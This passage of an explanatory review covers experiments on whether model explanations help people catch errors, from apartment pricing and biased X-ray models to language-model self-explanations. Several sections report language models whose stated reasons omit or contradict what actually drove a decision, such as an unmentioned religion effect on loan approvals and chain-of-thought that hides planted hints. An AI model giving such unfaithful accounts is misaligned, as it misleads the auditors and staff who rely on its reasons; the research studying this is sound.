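Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated price, by about $110,000 on both apartments. With it, both groups corrected more, and the remaining differences were not significant. The warning did not fully correct the estimates, though. Both apartments are invented, so they have no actual sale prices, but the seven ordinary apartments of 532 to 550 square feet in the study sold for between $455,000 and $824,000. Even the lowest average estimate for 350 square feet was above that range.

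The warning also had an advantage that a real one would lack, because the researchers knew which apartments were odd and why, and could name the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. That model would miss some odd apartments and flag some ordinary ones, where people already deviated too much from the first model's predictions.

### Overload or persuasion?

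Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute their results to information overload, in which a display full of numbers draws attention away from the apartment and people don't notice that it is strange. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, each person's guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model guessed accurately and so saw a high number, while people with a black box guessed too low because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Anchoring on this guess can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step.

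The overload account fits the effect of the warning and the poor results of the clear eight-feature group on ordinary apartments, but it fits the results on the odd apartments less well. If too many numbers were the problem, people should have missed the mistake much more often with eight coefficients than with two, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether they corrected it. The gap appeared in the fourth experiment even though people had only two coefficients and a constant to take in.

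Another possible explanation is that people find the coefficients persuasive. A price of $1.5 million for a small apartment looks absurd on its own, but less so next to a sum in which three bathrooms contribute $1,050,000. A warning would help in either case, so the fourth experiment can't separate the two explanations. *What do we even know about interpretability?* (Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman) offers some evidence for persuasion. Its participants saw the same model either as a points score or as logically equivalent rules. They relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score had non-integer coefficients, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. If overload were the cause, the opposite should have happened, because the more complicated score would have been more distracting.

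The best design depends on which explanation is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them, which would reduce clutter. But if the problem is persuasion, people who ask will still be persuaded, and a note on what the model leaves out would help them more.

### Do other experiments agree?

Later studies mostly agree that showing people how a model works does not make them use it better, though few have tested whether people catch its mistakes. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) did compare an interpretable model with a black box while controlling for what people already believed. They found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that look equally interpretable.

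Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of an interpretable model. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day, and half the participants saw the curves. Among those who had to choose between using the model and working alone, 63.9% of people who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, and the difference was not significant. Average error was slightly lower with the curves (109 bikes against 116), but this could also be chance, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the curves only once, before they started, so the display may have been too easy to ignore. Letting people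 adjust the prediction by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The lack of a significant effect from showing the curves supports the New York result about following a model, though the experiment had no equivalent of the three-bathroom apartment to test whether people notice a model's mistakes.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) is the closest study to a replication, and its results partly differ. In it, 796 Mechanical Turk workers looked at explanations of two models of Airbnb prices and tried to pick the more accurate model. The number of features shown made no difference, whereas in the New York study it had a large effect on how well people predicted the model's output. The tasks differ, though, and someone can predict a model's output well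 without knowing whether it is accurate. The results also show how little people may get from an explanation. Workers who saw weights from two kinds of simple linear model chose correctly 50.9% and 54.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% for workers who saw random numbers presented as an explanation. Workers who saw SHAP explanations did best, at 61.6%.

### Lay participants and a linear model

The participants who estimated New York apartment prices had no expertise and received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. A professional valuer with money at stake might notice three bathrooms immediately, but expertise does not guarantee it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of a multinational fashion company.

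The model was also unusually simple, with one flaw that anyone could find by arithmetic. None of these experiments used a language model. Steerling-8B lists up to 32 named concepts, four times as many items as in the display that New York participants handled worst, but we can't infer from the apartment experiments how a loan officer would handle such a list. Orgad and colleagues argue that developers should measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, because earlier research suggests they don't reliably do so.

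Average accuracy would not have exposed the problem. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model did as well as people with the black-box version, and the harm appeared only on extremely rare kinds of apartment. Lenders, however, do get unusual applicants, such as someone with a high income and no credit history. A bank that checked only its overall error rate would not see that its staff were accepting the model's worst mistakes about these applicants.

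The researchers did benefit from the visible coefficients. They saw that the model added $350,000 per bathroom, realised it would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms, and built their test cases around that flaw. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price apartments, the researchers were looking for a fault.

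## Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model that showed its evidence

The people who missed the apartment model's mistakes were laypeople with little at stake. Doctors know far more about pneumonia than those participants knew about New York property, so we might expect them to notice when a diagnostic model uses the wrong evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. The team gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants advice from deliberately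 biased models, and showed about half of them which parts of the X-ray had most affected the advice.

The explanations for these models' predictions were post-hoc heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions of an image that most affect a prediction. The models themselves were not interpretable by design. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded Grad-CAM and other techniques under a 2016 programme that, according to Afroogh and colleagues, brought post-hoc explanation into the mainstream.

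### Three planted biases

Each clinician worked through nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. Each description included the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), since a patient could have several of these or none. Clinicians judged two cases without AI, to establish a baseline. In six other cases they saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the clinicians did not know which kind they were seeing. The ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague who, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, was always right.

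The trials.co copy of the trial's registry entry, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the three biases. One model always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, and the third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. Clinicians in the explanation group saw a heatmap with any score above 50, including the inflated scores.

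AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy with each kind of advice:

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Had the heatmaps led clinicians to discard the biased scores, accuracy would have returned to about 73%. The heatmaps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, which had no planted fault, but their effect should have been far larger with the biased model if they were helping clinicians find the fault.

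The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that most of the loss in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. One would expect this from biases that only push scores up. The mistakes also affected treatment. Clinicians who saw biased predictions chose the correct treatment 55.1% of the time, with or without heatmaps, compared with 70.3% when they had no AI.

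### What the clinicians would have had to notice

The University of Michigan published two of the heatmaps. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia shows a bright cloud over the left lung. The biased model's heatmap for a patient without pneumonia highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. The team had trained this model to predict age and then presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so the heatmap correctly highlighted the bones, which lose density with age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such explanations obvious and was surprised that clinicians kept relying on the scores.

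However, rejecting the advice took several steps. A clinician had to see that the coloured areas lay outside the lungs, and to know that the colours marked what had affected the score rather than where the disease was. They then had to work out that bones reveal little about pneumonia but a good deal about age. Finally, they had to conclude that the model was wrong, rather than that it had detected something too subtle for a person to see. The heatmap helps mainly with the first step, because it shows only a location, and the reader has to guess what the model found there. The COPD bias may have been even harder to recognise, because if the filter changed the whole X-ray, no single region could reveal it.

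The later steps depend on knowing that a model can fail in this way. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the clinicians were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before. Someone who thinks a model's errors are random has little reason to take one odd heatmap as a sign that the model fails for all elderly patients. The cases were also difficult. Clinicians working alone got about a quarter of their judgements wrong, so they had some reason to defer to a model even when its heatmap puzzled them.

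According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training and practice with explanations, and that text might describe a model's behaviour better than images do. No radiologists took part, and a radiologist would probably have been quicker to question a pneumonia score based on vertebrae. But the kinds of clinicians this study recruited make most treatment decisions in a hospital. Answering an online survey is also calmer than working on a ward, and Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote in a JAMA editorial that they expected time pressure to make such errors worse.

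### Hiding the advice instead of explaining it

If clinicians can't recognise bad advice, a hospital could try to keep it from them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. One group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The experiment did not include explanations.

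When the model's prediction was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time if they saw it, compared with 62% without AI. Withholding the prediction recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then left more sick patients untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. Their test also favored the method because it used the patients' known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions, and a hospital using the model wouldn't have those diagnoses yet.

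### Annotations on brain scans

Another trial appears to contradict the JAMA result. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reported in October on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In the study, 50 radiologists and 75 novices, who were medical trainees and physicians from other specialties, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Everyone read the scans under three conditions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations drawn on the scan. The predictions were right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) had already described what is evidently the same trial, with the same number of participants and scans and the same three conditions.

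When the model was right and its advice came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who gets 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with this advice. Clinicians' confidence also rose a little. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan, but this could be due to chance.

The figure of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes any effect the prediction would have had without the annotations. It also leaves out the cases where the model was wrong. Better evidence for the annotations comes from Gaube and colleagues, who found that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

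The two trials mostly agree. The clinicians in the JAMA study also did better with a standard model and its heatmaps than they did alone. They went wrong when the advice was biased, and the gain that Yesil reports is for correct advice only. The gain reported in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limit, because participants never received wrong advice. A trial without wrong advice can't show whether an explanation helps people judge a model or simply makes them agree with it more.

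### Why some explanations help more than others

Even so, there are good reasons why an annotation might work better than a heatmap. An annotation marks the supposed bleed, so the reader can look at that spot and decide whether there is blood. The reader can do this even if the annotation doesn't faithfully show how the model arrived at its prediction. Novak (2026) describes a commercial tool, qER, that lists the abnormalities it detects and marks them on the relevant slices of the scan. A Grad-CAM heatmap instead marks what influenced the score, so if it highlights the vertebrae, looking at them more closely won't tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia.

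Annotations help only with what the model finds. The model can't mark a bleed it missed, so a clinician who checks only the marked places will miss it too.

Heatmaps have done little to improve accuracy elsewhere. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the further gain was not significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as highly understandable and trustworthy. Given the JAMA study, such ratings offer little reassurance. The review judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias.

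The format of a written explanation also affects how well radiologists use advice from language models, according to a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues reported in HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. The radiologists did best when the advice came with step-by-step reasoning, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Expertise is a less convincing explanation for the different results. Novices in the brain-scan trial found the annotations especially useful, and an earlier study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* also suggested that doctors from outside radiology may benefit most. Specialists often trust AI advice too little, whereas the clinicians in the JAMA study trusted it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human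 Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not improve on average when they saw them. Anything that makes advice more convincing will help people who reject too much of it but harm people who accept too much.

The timing of an explanation also matters. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of August 2026 in which clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation, and people relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view. This supports estimating first, the precaution that looked promising in the apartment experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* likewise recommends that radiologists read a scan unaided and record their impression before they see the model's.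 But this precaution may lead clinicians to ignore good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than following bad advice.

Whether underreliance or overreliance causes more errors depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a clinician rejects 20% of correct predictions and accepts 50% of wrong ones. Over 100 scans with 80 correct predictions, as in the brain-scan trial, underreliance causes 16 errors and overreliance causes 10. With only 50 correct predictions, underreliance would cause 10 errors and overreliance 25. The finding that underreliance does more harm therefore partly reflects how often the trial's model was right. It should hold even more strongly for a better model whose errors are scattered at random.

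A biased model's errors are concentrated in particular groups of patients. Suppose a model's only fault is that it diagnoses pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. If these patients are a tenth of the hospital's total and 40% of them have pneumonia, the model diagnoses 94% of all patients correctly but gets 60% of those aged 80 or over wrong. For a doctor on a geriatric ward, overreliance is a much greater danger than underreliance, even though the model is accurate for the hospital as a whole.

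### What carries over to interpretable models

In both Michigan studies, wrong advice did harm even without an explanation, and there's no reason to expect an interpretable model's wrong advice to do less harm if nobody reads the display. But the heatmaps' weakness is largely a weakness of post-hoc explanation. An interpretable score would list "aged 80 or over" with its points, so nobody would have to infer from highlighted bones that the model was using age. A reviewer could find the fault before the model was used on patients, as the doctors in Lipton's example could with asthma.

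A doctor looking at one patient might still accept it. Older people are more prone to pneumonia, so age looks like a sensible item on the list, and the fault is in how much weight the model gives it. The $350,000 bathroom was plausible in the same way. The X-ray filter would be harder to catch, because no designer would think to make it one of a model's named concepts. Its influence could instead leak in through a concept with a harmless-sounding name, much as Steerling-8B's designers worried that "sports" could carry information about gender.

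The trial closest to testing an interpretable design is a small one by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reported in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Like PRISM, the model they adapted to estimate the age of a fetus is based on prototypes. Its predictions reduced the average error of ten sonographers from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but trust, reliance and performance varied between them. The trial did not test whether clinicians could catch a planted bias.

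Clinicians mainly ask for practical guidance on using models, rather than a view inside them. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their daily work. For the biased pneumonia model, the most useful guidance would have been a single sentence telling doctors to ignore the score for patients aged 80 or over, but someone would first have had to test the model separately on older patients. The interviewed clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, and said they had little legal or organisational support when a system made an error.

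## Language models that explain their answers in words

The Michigan researchers thought text explanations might work better than images. Language models can write such explanations, but readers may mistake good writing for good reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on whether a model's explanations of its own answers help people tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

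### More confident, but no more accurate

The first experiment used RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight candidates. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for the image model DCNet.

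| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. However, they had already committed to an answer twice before seeing the explanation, so it had little chance to change their minds.

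The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each person a single display from the start. One hundred people, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw a model's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each of the eight candidates. The researchers chose puzzles so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. A recovery meant rejecting the model's wrong answer and choosing the right one. Recovery is harder than avoiding overreliance, because a person who rejects the model's answer can still pick another wrong one.

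People recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors when they had a written explanation and from 37.5% when they had the probabilities. Each group faced 80 wrong answers in total, so these figures stand for 13 recoveries and 30. The explanation group also followed more of the correct answers, though (84.2% against 75.8%). With six correct answers in every ten,

accuracy = 0.6 × share of correct answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong answers recovered

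The score was 57.0% with the explanation and 60.5% with the probabilities. All four groups with a model scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

### How the conclusion changed

According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was originally titled "The Persuasion Paradox", and its abstract said that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". When the team revised it in August 2026, the recovery rates stayed the same, but the new version gave a p-value of .055 for the differences in recovery across the four displays. If the display made no difference, chance would still produce differences at least this large in about 5.5% of such experiments, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The paper now concludes that "no single support strategy is universally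 effective".

The difference narrowly missed the 5% limit, which is hardly evidence that the displays work equally well. More seriously, the groups saw different mistakes. People with explanations saw Claude's errors and people with probabilities saw DCNet's, on puzzles that the researchers selected separately, and some errors may have been easier to spot. The probabilities also showed DCNet's second choice, so someone who doubted its top candidate could pick the runner-up without solving the puzzle. The difference should be tested in a larger experiment, but deployers shouldn't choose a display based on this result.

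The third experiment is the main reason for the new conclusion. In it, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The model again got six of the ten right.

| Display | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
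| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations did best, and the people who read them were the only group to beat the 60% that the model scored alone. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors. (The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. The accuracy result is safer because separate comparisons between the groups support it.)

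According to the first version of the paper, words suit a verbal problem, but someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate them back into shapes. The effort of checking may matter too. SmarterArticles describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiter weighs the effort of a check. Someone who reads that an argument confuses correlation with causation can check the passage to see whether it does. The prompt may also have helped, because it asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four answers rather than a defence of one. The task, the model and the style of explanation all changed between experiments, so nobody can yet say which made the difference.

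A model's written argument can help even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, just as an annotation on a brain scan can. But an applicant who was refused a loan needs more than a good argument for refusing loans, because they want to know what caused their own refusal.

### Why written reasons can miss the cause

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these steps often differ from the model's actual calculation, even though they look like a record of it. In one study they cite, researchers traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described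 adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup table.

The mismatch arises partly because a transformer carries out many calculations at once, while text presents steps one after another. A model may also have several routes to the same answer. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144, so the written step had made little difference. Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation name the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but don't expect it to list every internal calculation. They acknowledge that much of the evidence about internal workings comes from small models.

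Other researchers put a hint such as "the answer is C" into a prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and few real prompts contain a planted answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision in prompts without planted hints.

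Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025 relied on it as a true account of how a model works, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. They also warn that training a model to pass a check on its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. The LessWrong critic had the same worry about Steerling-8B's concepts.

### The same debts, described in two ways

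Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether stated reasons match actual causes in decisions like a lender's. Seven language models acted as loan officers, recruiters or university admissions officers. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. Software then produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one factor, and the model under test decided both and wrote its reasons. The researchers reported a factor as a hidden cause if it passed two tests:

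- it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain;
- the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

Religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications, but the model rarely mentioned it in its explanations. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 loans. When its decisions on a pair of applications differed, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed a refusal to an approval. The model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, calling it an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and saying the applicant's good credit outweighed it when it approved the loan. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would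 have found nothing wrong with it.

Every hidden gender effect in the study favoured women, and every hidden racial effect favoured minority applicants. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

The method behind the 12.4% figure reports only factors that models rarely cite, so the figure was bound to be low. It doesn't measure how often self-explanations are unfaithful in general, because the models openly cited many other factors that affected their decisions. The method can also miss the worst explanations, because it counts a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described applicants' demographics as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics did affect the decision, that denial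 would mislead an auditor more than leaving them out would.

Changing one factor without changing others is also difficult, since a new first name may suggest class or age as well as gender. An automated check removed 42% of the proposed factors for problems of this kind, but some flawed ones may have got through. Even so, an effect as strong as the one for religion needs an explanation, because a sentence that the model almost never cited changed so many decisions.

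### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose judging explanations by how well they help someone predict what the model will do next. In their experiment, a second language model saw a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, along with the first model's answer. It then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

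gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the next case wrong. One came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve and kill the men.

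Some of the gain comes from having any sensible explanation to read. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained, so the model's own explanation added only a little.

This is compatible with what Arcuschin and colleagues found. If late payments decide most of a lender's cases, an explanation that cites late payments will predict most decisions correctly. The same explanation could omit an effect of religion that changes four decisions in a hundred, and the average gain would barely fall. A deployer can therefore learn a lot from self-explanations about how a model usually behaves, but can't use them to rule out discrimination.

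Written reasoning is probably more faithful on hard problems. Barez and colleagues accept that when a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, its answer depends on those steps. But a model may not need written steps to decide whether to approve a loan, so the reasons it gives could play no part in the decision. Barez and colleagues also accept that written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour even if it is incomplete.

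Larger models may also explain themselves better, though the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. They succeeded 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend among the Qwen 3 models, but no clear trend among the proprietary models that many deployers buy.

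### What a deployer can show instead

People can write explanations that win trust for wrong answers. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers. Staff therefore need help deciding which answers to doubt.

One option is to show a calibrated confidence figure. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Marusich and colleagues in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with predictions alone. But the figure has to track accuracy. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, which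 may be why the probabilities didn't help.

A lender can check calibration wherever it eventually learns the right answer, such as the income on a payslip or whether an approved borrower repaid. It should check each kind of applicant separately, because a model's stated certainty can be accurate overall but badly wrong for one group. Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers as 90% certain and gets 900 right. If 100 of those answers concern people with no credit history, and the model gets only 50 of them right, then it is right on 850 of the other 900, or 94%. The 90% figure is far too high for the people with no credit history, whose applications most need careful review.

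A model's confidence can also determine whether its answer or a person's is used. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in the puzzle experiment would have been 69.5%, higher than in any of the actual groups, if the model's answer had been used whenever its top two candidates were more than 10 percentage points apart, and the person's answer otherwise. But they calculated this afterwards from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, and people may behave differently when they know that a case has been left to them, as clinicians did in the Michigan study of withheld predictions.

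A deployer can also show the evidence for each reason beside it, such as the relevant line of the application. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates and to say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A loan officer who sees "no proof of income" beside a payslip can dismiss the reason at once. The reason might still be faithful to how the model decided, if the model overlooked the payslip.

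Sources let staff check whether a reason is true, but not whether it caused the decision. The debt ratio was accurate in both religion cases. When Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile, one group of three models switched to that candidate more often than when the added sentence was irrelevant, but a second group showed no reliable effect. People may also trust a citation without opening it, so a deployer should find out how often its staff follow the links.

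A warning works best if it is specific. In the first puzzle experiment, participants saw a notice that the model had been right about 76% of the time, yet they reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing its answers. Every participant saw the notice, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. But its figure applied to every answer, so it gave no clue about which ones to reject, unlike the red warning in the apartment experiments.

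To write such a warning, a lender could test its own model on pairs of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. They found that two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, and rarely gave this as a reason. A lender using one of them could tell its staff that the model favours formal writing, that its explanations seldom mention this, and that they should judge informal applications themselves. If the hidden factor were religion, a warning wouldn't be enough, and the lender would have to fix the model or stop using it.

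## Discriminatory and faulty models approved because they came with explanations

Data scientists often decide whether a model is good enough for loan officers or doctors to use, and they have tools for looking inside it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists use these tools.

The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and identified six common problems in their work. They then built these problems into an exercise that used 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. A model trained on these records learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be high earners.

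Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model trained on it. Six had an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, like the one in the bike-rental experiment. The other five had an opaque model with SHAP charts. Both models were about 90% accurate.

| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
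| Many high earners have the age 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs contain the same information | 3 |
| The ranges for working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

These counts are generous because the team credited any sign of confusion or suspicion. The problem that most people noticed, the age of the data, can also be found without a chart. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Kaur told MIT Technology Review (*Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse*, 2020) that it was particularly surprising to see people make up stories to justify such oddities.

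### Scrambled charts and the decision to deploy

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment and were no more likely to voice suspicions about it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% rated it unfavourably. One person who saw scrambled charts wrote that a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

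Depending on the chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants could accurately explain what its scores meant, and around half didn't understand them at all. Participants with the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This is an advantage of interpretable models, but it didn't make people less willing to deploy one.

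Everyone in the survey saw an explanation, so we can't tell whether people would have been more cautious without one. Some participants based their ratings on the model's good performance figures. Still, if participants had been using the charts to judge the model, wrong labels should have lowered their deployment ratings.

### A model that fails every Black man

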